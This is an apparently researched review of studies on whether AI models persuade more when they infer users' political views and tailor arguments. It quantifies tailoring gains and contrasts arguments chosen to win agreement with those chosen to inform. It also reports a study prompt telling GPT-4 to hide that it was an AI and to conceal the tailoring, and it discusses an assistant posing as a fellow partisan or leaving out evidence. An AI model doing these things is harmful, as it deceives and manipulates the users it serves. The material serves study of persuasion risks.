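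The later study also shows how a system could choose questions before it has any survey data. The researchers had GPT-4 answer the Smartvote questions 50 times as a member of each of eight parties or party groups, and used the answers to build the first version of the statistical model. Starting from this version reduced errors in predicting real people's answers, compared with starting from random settings. A language model's knowledge of which views usually go together is therefore good enough to start with, but the system should give real answers more weight as they arrive, because language models tend to exaggerate how closely views are connected.

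### Why a conspiracy theory is harder to predict than a party

A person's party is relatively easy to predict because party affiliation is common and many things are weakly related to it, including religion, region and hundreds of opinions. Few of these help much in predicting whether someone believes the Moon landings were faked.

Rare beliefs are also hard to infer. If 5% of people hold a belief, the evidence in someone's writing must be more than 19 times as common among believers as among everyone else before that person is more likely than not to hold it. A model that always gives the most probable answer will therefore almost never attribute the belief to anyone.

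Current simulations add to this by making people too similar. The twins' answers varied less than real people's on 154 of 164 outcomes. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) advises the most caution for predictions about individuals. It finds simulations less suitable for rare or highly personal answers than for questions where most people choose the same few options.

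A question chosen to reduce overall uncertainty will also rarely target an uncommon belief. If the probability that a person holds the belief is 5%, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, so even a direct question about it would seem less valuable than one about an evenly divided issue. An assistant designed to find people who hold the belief would have to give it extra weight.

Errors in the labels also matter more when a belief is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 people hold a belief and all say so, but 2% of the others tick the same box by mistake or as a joke. Then 19 of the 69 people labelled as believers, or 28%, don't hold the belief. For a party that half of people support, the same error rate would make only 2% of the labelled supporters wrong.

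A model may not have learned how common a new belief is. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) reports four experiments by the polling firm Verasight, which has a commercial interest in surveying real people. One system's simulated poll came within 2.1 percentage points of a real one on approval of Donald Trump, but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. These errors are in the poll's overall percentages, not in guesses about individuals, but a model that misestimates how common a belief is will also misestimate how likely a particular person is to hold it.

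Carol believes that burglaries in her town have doubled in five years, and no poll covers that belief. Her party might be slight evidence that she thinks crime is rising, but a question to her assistant about stronger door locks, or a complaint about a neighbour's break-in, would be much better evidence.

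## How an inferred view could guide the choice of argument

An assistant that wanted to persuade a user could choose its argument to suit the user's inferred views. It would need four things:

1. several arguments for the same conclusion
2. an estimate of the user's views
3. a prediction of how far each argument would move someone with those views
4. a rule for choosing, such as taking the argument with the largest predicted effect

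It is difficult to predict an argument's effect on one person because nobody can observe that effect directly. The same person can't both read the argument and not read it. Researchers instead assign arguments at random and compare groups. In Jacobs-Harukawa's *Does Microtargeting Work?* (2021), people saw one of five advertisements against Joe Biden. The study used data from the people whose advertisement was chosen at random to train a model that predicts a viewer's opinion of Biden from the advertisement and the viewer's traits. Such a model can be used to compare the predicted effects of all five advertisements on a new person.

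### What tailoring is worth

Let τᵢⱼ be the effect of argument j on person i, measured in points of agreement. The value of tailoring is the average effect of the best argument for each person, minus the effect of the single best argument for everyone:

value = average over i of (maxⱼ τᵢⱼ) − maxⱼ (average over i of τᵢⱼ)

Suppose left-leaning and right-leaning people are equally common, and three arguments have these effects:

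| Argument | Left-leaning people | Right-leaning people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| B | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |
| C | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If A and B are the only arguments available, giving everyone the same one has an average effect of 2.5 points. Perfect inference raises the average to 4, a gain of 1.5. If the assistant guesses a person's side correctly with probability p, the average effect is 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p. At 75% accuracy, the average is 3.25, a gain of 0.75, which is half of the possible gain.

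With argument C available, perfect inference adds only 0.5 points. Tailoring works better than giving everyone C only if 1 + 3p is more than 3.5, which requires accuracy above 83%. At 75% accuracy, the assistant would do better with C for everyone. Guesses about party from non-political writing scored only about 0.7, even for committed partisans.

A better rule accounts for how sure the assistant is of each guess. Suppose it is 95% sure about a fifth of users and 70% sure about the rest, and is right that often, so its overall accuracy is still 75%. If it tailors the argument only for the first group and gives everyone else C, the average effect is 3.57, slightly better than giving everyone C.

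Tailoring also gains little when effects barely differ between groups. With two mirror-image arguments like A and B, the gain over using one of them for everyone is d × (p − ½), where d is the difference in effect between a matching and a mismatching argument. In the example, d is 3. If A instead moved left-leaning people 2.6 points and right-leaning people 2.4, and B did the reverse, d would be 0.2 and even perfect inference would add only 0.1 points.

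*An Item Response Theory Framework for Persuasion* (2022) describes arguments in a similar way, by separating an argument's popularity with everyone from its polarity, which is how much its appeal depends on the audience. In simplified form:

effect = popularity + polarity × person's position

On a scale where left-leaning people are at −1 and right-leaning people are at +1, A has a popularity of 2.5 and a polarity of −1.5, while C has a polarity of 0. Carol, the invented Republican voter, had an ideal point of 0.09, so A would move her 2.4 points and B would move her 2.6. C is clearly the best choice for her, regardless of how well the assistant knows her ideology. On a collection of online debates, the framework's best model was right 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and it did worse without the popularity term.

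### Moral reframing

Effects could differ partly because people have different values. Moral reframing means defending a position with values that its opponents hold. It builds on moral foundations theory, according to which liberals care more than conservatives about harm and fairness, while conservatives care more about loyalty, authority and purity.

In an experiment published in 2015, Americans read one of two articles in favour of universal health care. One called it a human right, and the other warned that uninsured people meant more infected and unclean Americans. Conservatives who read the second article supported Obamacare more than those who read the first, by 0.38 points on a five-point scale. In a related experiment, an article describing same-sex couples as proud, patriotic Americans raised conservatives' support for same-sex marriage by 0.52 points compared with an article about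 the history of skiing. Because the skiing article made no argument about marriage, this comparison shows that the reframed article persuaded people, rather than the usual fairness argument putting them off.

However, the "conservatives" in these results were fairly moderate. The figures are estimates for a person one standard deviation to the right of the mean in a left-leaning sample. In the health care experiment, that person would be at 4.7 on a seven-point scale where 4 is moderate.

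Moral reframing can also work without making it useful to tailor the argument to each reader. In a third experiment, liberals supported military spending more after reading that the military helps disadvantaged people than after reading a patriotic argument. Conservatives responded almost equally to both. Someone choosing between these two articles could therefore give everyone the one about helping disadvantaged people.

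Later evidence for moral reframing is mixed. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates* tested arguments about the 2016 presidential candidates. In its second study, the predicted difference between liberals and conservatives was not statistically significant for two of the three outcomes and was borderline for the third. *Red, white, and blue enough to be green* (Wolsko and colleagues, 2016) had reported that appeals to conservative values made conservatives more supportive of environmental protection. *The limits of moral framing in promoting pro-environmentalism* (Voit, Twardawski and Fischer, 2026) repeated the test in two studies and found that such appeals did not narrow the gap between liberals and conservatives.

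Small experiments are poorly suited to this question because measuring the difference in effect between two equal groups takes about four times as many people as measuring the average effect with the same precision. Much larger experiments, called megastudies, test many messages at once. Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested ten messages on 13,544 Americans. Six changed several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points, and the effects varied little by party, so tailoring those messages by party would have gained almost nothing.

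Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, found something closer to argument C. They tested 17 ways of encouraging 31,324 Americans to take part in climate advocacy. An appeal to keep America's natural wonders pure and sacred was among the most effective overall, and it also worked on Republicans. The most consistently effective approach overall stressed what people can achieve together and how good it feels, and it was also the best for Democrats. Tailoring might still help if Republicans respond best to something else, but it would have to improve on messages that already work widely.

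An assistant can also go wrong by inferring someone's values from their politics. *Red, blue, and morally alike* (Reinero, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 3,455 people, in which care and compassion was the top moral value for most liberals and most conservatives. Matching a climate message to a person's actual top value helped modestly across the political spectrum, but assuming the wrong value backfired among moderates and conservatives.

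Tailoring requires more accurate inferences if mismatched arguments backfire. If a mismatched argument moved people one point in the wrong direction, tailoring with A and B would yield 5p − 1 points and would beat C only if p were above 90%. More information about a person doesn't necessarily make tailoring more persuasive. According to MIT News, a study of political advertisements by Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues found that targeting people by several attributes was no more persuasive than targeting them by one.

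### Prior beliefs and who can be moved

People's existing views strongly affect which side of a debate they prefer. Durmus and Cardie (2018), in *Exploring the Role of Prior Beliefs for Argument Persuasion*, collected 67,315 debates and 198,759 votes from Debate.org. They predicted each voter's choice from the debaters' language, from whether the voter shared a debater's ideology or religion, and from the two kinds of information together.

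| Basis for the prediction | Who got more points (politics) | Who changed the voter's mind (religion) |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common side | 50.9% | 56.1% |
| Best language features | 59.6% | 65.4% |
| Shared ideology or religion | 80.4% | 65.4% |
| Both | 81.8% | 66.4% |

Shared ideology predicted points in politics debates far better than language did. Part of this advantage was unavoidable, because a prediction based only on language must be the same for every voter in a debate and so could be right at most 75.4% of the time. Voters could also see the debaters' profiles, and may have given points to their own side regardless of what that side wrote. In religion debates, where the outcome measured was whether voters changed their minds, shared religion did no better than language.

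These results concern people choosing between opposite conclusions. An assistant arguing for a fixed conclusion needs to know which argument would work best, and a person's views might not affect that. Suppose argument A moves left-leaning people 4 points and right-leaning people 2, while argument B moves them 3 and 1. Ideology then strongly affects how far people move, but A works better for both groups, so tailoring the argument to ideology would not help.

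*Argument Strength is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2017) found that, after reading factual, emotional or balanced arguments, people who started out neutral changed their beliefs more than people with entrenched views. Knowing who is neutral helps a campaign decide whom to contact, but that alone doesn't help an assistant decide what to tell the user it is already talking to.

### Answering the person's own reason

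A person's stated reason may be more useful than their ideology. Suppose Carol wants more police patrols because she is 95% sure that burglaries in her town have doubled. If she were certain of the increase, there would be a 90% chance that she supported more patrols, and if she were certain it hadn't happened, the chance would be 40%. The effect of changing her belief is then:

change in support = change in belief × (0.90 − 0.40)

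Evidence that lowered Carol's belief from 95% to 30% would lower her probability of support by about 33 points. Suppose her neighbour wants more patrols mainly out of respect for the police, so that the neighbour's probability of support is 85% with the belief and 80% without it. The same evidence would then lower the neighbour's probability of support by only about 3 points. Carol and her neighbour might have the same party, ideology and stance on patrols, so an assistant that knew only those would miss this difference.

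An assistant could often learn the reason for a person's view by asking, "Why do you think that?" Some evidence suggests that responding to the other side's arguments works. Durmus and Cardie cite a 2016 study of formal debates in which the side that adapted to its opponents' points was more likely to win. This is a correlation, and skilled debaters may be better at both adapting and winning.

### Predicting persuasion from a user's history

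Even an argument's average effect is hard to predict. *How experiments help campaigns persuade voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. According to PoliSciData, common theories of advertising had limited power to predict which advertisements would persuade.

Predicting which argument will persuade a particular person is harder still. Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, tried it with data from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark the comments that changed their mind. (This is a different team from the one that simulated people from interviews.) Their method works in four steps:

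1. A small language model reads the post and writes a question about its author, such as whether they value individual autonomy over collective benefit in health care.
2. A search tool finds the author's most relevant earlier posts and comments.
3. A second model summarises these in a profile.
4. A third model reads the profile, the post and a comment, and predicts whether the comment would change the author's mind.

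The researchers trained the first two models to produce questions and profiles that led to correct predictions. The data covered 1,676 posts by 1,326 people, including 168 posts by 69 people used for testing. Each test post had an average of 2.5 comments that changed the author's mind and 35 that did not.

| Model making the prediction | F1 without history | F1 with profile | AUC without history | AUC with profile |
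|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.346 | 0.400 | 0.568 | 0.616 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.328 | 0.466 | 0.654 | 0.683 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.253 | 0.279 | 0.642 | 0.630 |

The paper emphasises the rise in F1 for Llama-3.3-70B, but AUC is more informative for choosing an argument because it measures how often the model ranks a comment that changed the author's mind above one that didn't. Llama ranked the successful comment higher 65% of the time without the author's history and 68% with it, so much of the rise in F1 may come from a better cutoff between "yes" and "no" rather than a better ranking of the comments. For GPT-4o mini, the ranking got slightly worse with the history.

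Even the model without history could read the post, where the author had usually explained the opinion. The small gain in AUC is therefore what a profile adds to the person's stated view and reasons.

With all three models, demographic profiles did worse than profiles from a trained profile writer. On political posts, training the profile writer didn't help Llama-3.1-8B, which the researchers attribute to the importance of group identity in political persuasion. The three models' rankings of which of a person's earlier posts were useful were almost uncorrelated, with rank correlations between −0.005 and 0.083. If certain posts revealed how to persuade someone, the rankings should agree more. The models are from 2024, and newer ones may do better. However, people on this forum have invited others to change their minds, which most users of an assistant haven't done.

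### Tracing beliefs during a conversation

An assistant could also update its prediction as the user responds. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) analyses 255 conversations in which GPT-5 tried to persuade people. In most of them, participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 after each message. The researchers sorted 84 participants' ratings into two groups. In one, 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 moved a long way early on, then drifted partly back, ending about 44 points closer. An assistant that relied only on the first few replies would overestimate its final effect on the second group.

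Moore and colleagues then built simulated people so that a persuader could try out arguments on them. Each simulated person has a small network of beliefs. For example, "short-form feeds reduce attention span" supports "social media are making people stupid". A language model splits the persuader's message into separate claims and matches each claim to the relevant beliefs. A formula adjusts those beliefs, and the language model writes a reply.

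An AI judge scored these simulated conversations 81.3 out of 100 for how human they seemed, compared with 80.0 for real people and 64.7 for an ordinary language model playing the part. But when the simulations started from real people's beliefs on one claim, they predicted those people's final beliefs only slightly better than the ordinary model did, with an average error of 0.143 against 0.145. Moore and colleagues treat this comparison as a pilot.

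A more serious fault of the ordinary model was that merely repeating a claim often changed its answer. In one test, a persuader only repeated that governments should have the right to censor the internet, and the simulated person's agreement rose from 3% to 92%. GPT-5's arguments had almost no effect on the same simulated person. An assistant that tested its arguments on such a simulation could easily choose one that wouldn't work on the user.

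### Choosing an argument to inform or to win agreement

The same inference can also help an assistant explain things accurately. Park, Park and colleagues list tutoring and health coaching alongside targeted marketing as uses for their kind of prediction, and Moore and colleagues describe their work as dual use. An assistant trying to win agreement would pick the argument that moves the user furthest towards its conclusion, while one trying to inform would pick the argument that brings the user's belief closest to what the evidence supports.

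Suppose the police records are incomplete and support only a 50% probability that burglaries in Carol's town have doubled. One argument would lower her confidence in the increase from 95% to 50%, and another, which leaves out the records that support her view, would lower it to 20%. An assistant designed to talk her out of supporting more patrols would use the second argument, while one designed to inform her would use the first. Either choice would require information about what she believes and how she would respond.

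*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) scored participants on accuracy rather than agreement. They judged factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing either one AI adviser or two that argued opposite sides. Hearing both sides improved accuracy by 15.2% among people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and by 4.7% among sceptics. Because both groups gained, an assistant meant to inform people could present both sides to everyone without inferring their beliefs.

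## Whether tailoring to a person's views persuades more

In a fair test of tailoring, the same model argues for the same conclusion to two groups of people but has information about the people in only one group. The gain from tailoring is the difference between the groups' average opinions afterwards. A third group, which hears no argument, lets researchers measure how persuasive the model is overall, which can be very persuasive even without tailoring.

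Most of the estimates below come with a 95% interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. If the interval for a gain includes zero, the data are also consistent with tailoring having no effect.

### The largest trial

The most precise estimate comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*. They analysed 76,977 responses from 42,357 adults in the United Kingdom, who talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions. The model tried to win the person over to the position, and people rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers gave the models personal information in three ways:

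- **In the prompt.** The model received the person's starting opinion and the person's own written explanation of it.
- **In training.** The researchers trained models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations. Around half of the training conversations included the person's opinion, explanation and nine other facts, such as age, ideology and party.
- **In choosing replies.** A second model predicted how persuasive each of 12 or 20 possible replies would be, and the system sent the best one. For half of the people, this predictor also received the personal information.

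Without personal information, the models moved people by 8.5 percentage points. Adding this information increased the effect by an average of 0.43 points across all methods (0.22 to 0.64), or about 5% of the original effect. No method added more than one point in any of the studies. In the largest test, GPT-4o's prompt included people's opinions and explanations in half of about 25,600 conversations. This added 0.62 points (0.23 to 1.01). The same method made no measurable difference in an earlier round on ten issues.

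Other changes had much larger effects in the same trial. The table compares each instruction with a plain request to be as persuasive as possible.

| Change | Effect in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 | 0.22 to 0.64 |
| Telling it to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Telling it to appeal to the person's moral values | −0.78 | −1.23 to −0.33 |
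| Choosing replies with a predictor, open models | 2.32 | 1.89 to 2.75 |
| Choosing replies with a predictor, company models | 0.63 | 0.21 to 1.05 |
| Using GPT-4o from March 2025, not August 2024 | 3.50 | 2.91 to 4.09 |
| Using ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 | 1.07 to 2.13 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were probably the same size and differed in how OpenAI trained them after the initial training on text. The difference in persuasiveness between them was eight times the gain from personal information. Training a predictor of persuasive replies helped open models a lot, but it helped the companies' own models only slightly more than personal information did. Moral reframing, which had mixed results in earlier experiments with human-written messages, made the models less persuasive here.

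Conversations averaged seven turns, so people could explain their views even to models that started without personal information. The 0.43 points therefore measure the benefit of knowing those views beforehand, not the full benefit of adapting to the person. Conversations persuaded more than a fixed 200-word message, by 2.9 points (1.5 to 4.4) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (2.6 to 4.7) for GPT-4.5. Some of that advantage may come from adapting to people's replies, but a conversation also has room for more arguments, and the trial doesn't separate the two.

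### Smaller trials that found no clear gain

Before these conversations, researchers had tested single messages. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024), GPT-4 wrote messages on four issues for 8,587 people, and some messages were tailored to demographic and political facts the people had reported. The system message told GPT-4 not to reveal that it was an AI and to try to keep people from noticing the tailoring, because voters tend to disapprove of both. Tailored messages moved people by 4.8 points and untailored ones by 6.2. The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.226), and the figures imply an interval of about −3.6 to 0.9 points for the gain from tailoring.

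Critics warned against taking this as proof that AI can't personalise persuasion. Hackenburg and Margetts agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), noting that they had tested one model with one kind of prompt. They expected later experiments to find some advantage from tailoring. The small gain in the larger trial fits that prediction and also lies within the earlier trial's interval.

A model given more facts about each person was no more persuasive. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, ran two experiments with GPT-4, one with 1,862 Americans on immigration and one with 1,819 on how teachers should handle politics in the classroom. To write the tailored message, GPT-4 received 11 facts about the person from a survey, including religion, occupation, income, party and ideology, with instructions to use them without mentioning them.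 People who already had a view received a message arguing against it.

All the approaches moved people by roughly 2.5 to 4 points on average. Neither the tailored message nor a six-turn conversation was clearly better than a generic message. Argyle and colleagues estimate that they could have reliably detected differences of more than about 1.5 points. They can therefore rule out the large gains that theories of tailoring predict, but not a gain of half a point. Detecting a difference of 0.43 points with the same design would take about 12 times as many people.

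The strictest comparison comes from the 2025 Polish presidential election. In Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a model argued for either Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki. In its standard form, it knew whom the person intended to vote for, how strongly they preferred that candidate, how likely they were to vote and which issue they cared about most. It also read the person's reasons for caring about that issue. Other versions changed one part of the instructions:

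- **No tailoring.** The model received nothing about the person. It had to give reasons that would suit a general audience, and could only briefly acknowledge each reply before moving on.
- **No facts.** The model still knew about the person, but could not use facts, evidence or reasoned argument.
- **Minimal instructions.** The model knew about the person but received little advice on how to persuade.

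The 2,118 participants rated their preference from 0 (Trzaskowski) to 100 (Nawrocki). The effect is how much higher ratings were after talking to the pro-Nawrocki model than after talking to the pro-Trzaskowski one.

| Version of the model | Effect in points | Change from standard | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.9 | – | – |
| No tailoring | 8.4 | −1.6 | −6.0 to 2.9 |
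| No facts | 2.2 | −7.7 | −11.8 to −3.7 |
| Minimal instructions | 8.1 | −1.8 | −6.3 to 2.7 |

Removing all tailoring, even to people's replies, made no detectable difference to their preferences, but the interval is wide enough that tailoring could account for more than half of the standard model's effect or none of it. Turnout was a partial exception. Among Trzaskowski's supporters, the standard model arguing for him raised the stated likelihood of voting by 4.4 points (1.0 to 7.8), and removing tailoring cancelled that effect. Nawrocki's supporters showed no such pattern, and removing tailoring may even have made the model arguing for him more effective. The experiment involved many comparisons, so the result for Trzaskowski's supporters could easily be chance.

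### Trials that found a gain

The best-known evidence that tailoring persuades more comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paired 900 people with either another person or GPT-4 for a ten-minute debate on topics such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. In half of the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers told GPT-4 to "astutely use this information" to make its case more convincing.

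The researchers measured how much each kind of opponent raised the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent's side, compared with human opponents who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

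The last row is the paper's headline result, but the opponent was both a different kind of debater and better informed, so the result reflects both differences. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nevertheless cites the 81.2% as evidence of the "decisive role of personalization". That study can't measure the effect of personalization, because all its persuasive texts are tailored and its only untailored text is a neutral control.

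Comparing GPT-4 with personal data to GPT-4 without it isolates the effect of tailoring. Salvi and colleagues report only that this difference was significant (P = 0.04). Dividing one estimate by the other (1.812 ÷ 1.219) shows that personal data raised the odds of greater agreement by about 49%, and the P value implies an interval from roughly 2% to 120%. If 40% of people would have ended above some level of agreement without tailoring, about 50% would do so with it, though anything from just over 40% to 59% is consistent with the results. Each group had only 150 people.

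Without tailoring, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than a human. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) likewise found no overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people, although results varied widely between studies. It mainly compared models with people, so it doesn't show whether tailoring works.

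The debate format also makes the result harder to apply to an assistant. Salvi and colleagues told participants which side to argue, regardless of their own views. In every condition except tailored GPT-4, people tended to move towards the side they had argued for. Tailoring may therefore have worked partly by stopping people from talking themselves into a position, which rarely happens when a user asks an assistant a question.

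In one of the studies in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) also found that people rated AI-written political messages as more persuasive when the liberal or conservative moral values in them matched their own ideology. The standardised effect was 0.18 (0.03 to 0.33). People were also willing to donate more to politicians who used matching messages. Someone one standard deviation more liberal than average would give about $2 more out of $100 to the politician with the liberal message. Most of the effect came from the messages about fairness and loyalty.

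Tailoring can also use personality instead of politics. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, report that political advertisements matched to people's personalities worked better than unmatched ones. A model that had correctly inferred a user's party or beliefs would still need to know their personality to use this method.

### Why the trials disagree

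Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare the tailored message with. Matz and colleagues compared messages for liberals with messages for conservatives. A person's preference for the matching message shows that it is better than the mismatched one, but not that it is better than a good message written for everyone.

The results also depend on which outcome a study measures. Matz and colleagues asked people how persuasive a message seemed and how much they would donate, whereas most of the other trials measured changes in opinion. People may rate an argument highly because it expresses values they already hold, without changing their minds.

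Another reason is that tailored and generic messages can make similar arguments. Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of every message in one sentence. The tailored messages were worded recognisably differently from the generic ones, but the arguments largely overlapped. GPT-4 seems to have presented much the same case differently to each person. A trial like this tests one model's attempt at tailoring, which may be much less persuasive than choosing the best argument for each person.

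Message length could explain why Salvi and colleagues found a larger effect from tailoring. Their instructions limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, so it could make very few arguments. In 200 words, a model can include arguments about cost, fairness and safety, and most readers will find at least one that appeals to them. Choosing the right argument for the reader should matter more when there is room for only one. Nobody has tested this by varying the length of tailored messages, but it would also explain why tailoring adds little to a long conversation.

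The amount of information about each person doesn't explain why some studies found a gain from tailoring and others found little or none. Salvi and colleagues supplied six facts and found a gain, while Argyle and colleagues supplied nearly twice as many and found none. Hackenburg and colleagues supplied people's own reasons, which should be more useful than their age or party, but the gain was below one point.

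The evidence that tailoring works less well on divisive issues is also weak. Salvi and colleagues sorted their topics by how strongly people felt about them. Tailored GPT-4 had a significant advantage over humans on topics where opinions were weak or moderate, but not where they were strong. However, the estimate for strong opinions was still a 64% increase in the odds, and its interval, from −15% to +216%, is too wide to establish a weaker effect. A weaker effect would be consistent with the results of Argyle and colleagues, who deliberately chose divisive issues and found no gain from tailoring.

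Chance may be the most important explanation. With 150 people in each group, the estimated gain in odds in the debates had to be at least about 46% to be statistically significant. If tailoring really raised the odds by 10%, most trials of this size would produce no significant result, and any significant gain would be a large overestimate. A small gain is consistent with all the trials that compared tailored and untailored messages from the same model. Only the large trial is precise enough to estimate it, and its estimate is about a twentieth of the model's total effect.

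### Facts and fit when a person has stated a belief

An assistant can also respond to a specific belief and the reasons a person gives for it. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Belief barely changed among participants who talked to the model about something unrelated.

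Everyone whose theory the model challenged got a response to their own evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tailoring mattered. A general article with the same facts might have worked nearly as well for some theories, but for others it probably wouldn't have addressed the person's reasons.

*Just the Facts*, a 2025 follow-up by the same researchers, varied the model's instructions to find out why the conversations worked. They still worked under most of the instructions, but not when the model had to argue without facts and evidence. Similarly, in the Polish election experiment, about 84% of the standard model's effect remained without tailoring, and about 22% remained without facts. These percentages are uncertain, and the "no facts" version also banned reasoned argument of any kind, so some of the loss may come from the missing reasoning.

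Lin and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiment on the 2025 Canadian election. The standard model moved people about 4.6 points towards Mark Carney or 5.2 points towards Pierre Poilievre. A version that had the same information about each person but could not use facts moved them 2.0 and 2.5 points respectively. Without specific facts, the model instead compared the economy to a garden and the candidate to a skilled gardener.

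Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of factual claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the many versions of their models. Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with an estimated 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). At that rate, having information about a person's views in advance adds about as much persuasion as one or two more claims.

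When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more claims, but a smaller share were accurate (62%, compared with 78% under other instructions). The errors do not seem to have persuaded people, because telling another model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive.

The effects of facts and fit may also depend on each other. If Carol, the invented Republican voter, thinks burglaries have doubled because she saw a chart on Facebook, the most useful fact might be where the chart came from. None of these trials compared facts that answer the person's own reason with equally accurate facts that answer somebody else's. That comparison would measure how much fit matters in a conversation about a belief.

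### When people think the assistant is on the other side

Knowing a user's politics won't help an assistant persuade them much if they distrust it for political reasons. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) tested the effect of such distrust on 2,144 Americans who held one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT, running on GPT-4.1, received each person's answer and tried over three rounds to change their mind while staying truthful.

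Before the conversation, a quarter of the people saw a blank screen, and another quarter read that AI models can have biases, with no mention of a political direction. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. For half of this group, the warning also described the possible political ties of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and showed a photograph of him with a politician from that party (Nancy Pelosi for Republicans, Donald Trump for Democrats).

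| Message before the conversation | Fall in belief, on a 0–4 scale | Loss of persuasion | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – | – |
| Data favours the other party | 0.93 | 23% | 9% to 35% |
| The same, with Altman's political ties | 0.86 | 28% | 16% to 40% |

Without a warning, 34% of people completely abandoned the belief or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22% of those who saw the strongest warning. The effect was similar for Democrats and Republicans, and for people with strong and weak attachments to their party. The strongest warning made people write more and argue more with ChatGPT. They didn't become clearly more dismissive or put in less effort, so the warning seems to have made them defend their view rather than ignore the conversation.

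The 28% may be an underestimate, because DiGiuseppe and Robison chose people who had just agreed with a false or disputed statement, and some of them would have given a more moderate answer the second time without any conversation. If that accounts for 0.2 points of the fall in each group, the strongest warning removed 0.34 of the remaining 1.00 points, or 34% of the conversation's effect.

Losing a quarter of the effect is a much bigger change than the 5% that personal information added in the large British trial, although the two trials measured different outcomes in different people. A developer who wanted an assistant to persuade would therefore have more reason to make it seem politically neutral than to refine its choice of argument. Tailoring could even make the assistant less persuasive. If a Republican user noticed that ChatGPT had given a Democratic friend a very different answer,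 that might have the same effect as the warning. None of the trials tested what happens when people discover that an argument was tailored to them.

An assistant that had inferred a user's party could also adapt the identity it presents. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) used chatbots that sided with either the participant's party or the opposing one, and either agreed or disagreed with the participant on an issue. Most participants could tell afterwards whether the chatbot had agreed with them. They seem to have been worst at recognising disagreement from a chatbot on their own side, perhaps because it disagreed so politely. Presenting itself as a fellow Republican might therefore help an assistant avoid the resistance that DiGiuseppe and Robison observed, but this would deceive the user.

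### From survey answers to inferred views

In all the trials of political tailoring described above, the model got its information from people's answers to the researchers' questions. Park and colleagues note that earlier work on personalised persuasion also relied largely on explicit attributes of this kind. They built profiles from forum users' past posts instead, but never tested a tailored argument on anybody. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, from October 2026, still uses a questionnaire. The Princeton audit used real ChatGPT histories but didn't measure whether the answers changed anyone's opinion.

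Tailoring to guesses about people's views instead of their survey answers would normally reduce the gain in persuasion. If there were two arguments to choose from, and a wrong guess lost as much as a right guess gained, guesses that were right 70% of the time would keep 40% of the gain. The 0.43 points from the large trial would then shrink to 0.17. This is only a rough guide, because the models in that trial had much more information than people's party and weren't choosing between two fixed arguments.

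A long chat history might also be more useful for persuasion than a questionnaire. Over a year of chats, an assistant could learn which sources Carol trusts, which arguments she has already rejected and what happened when her neighbour's house was burgled. The surveys in these trials didn't collect such details. Current models are also much more capable than GPT-4 and may be better at using them to change the argument itself and not only its wording. But people's own explanations of their views were probably the most useful information in any of these trials, and they added less than a point.

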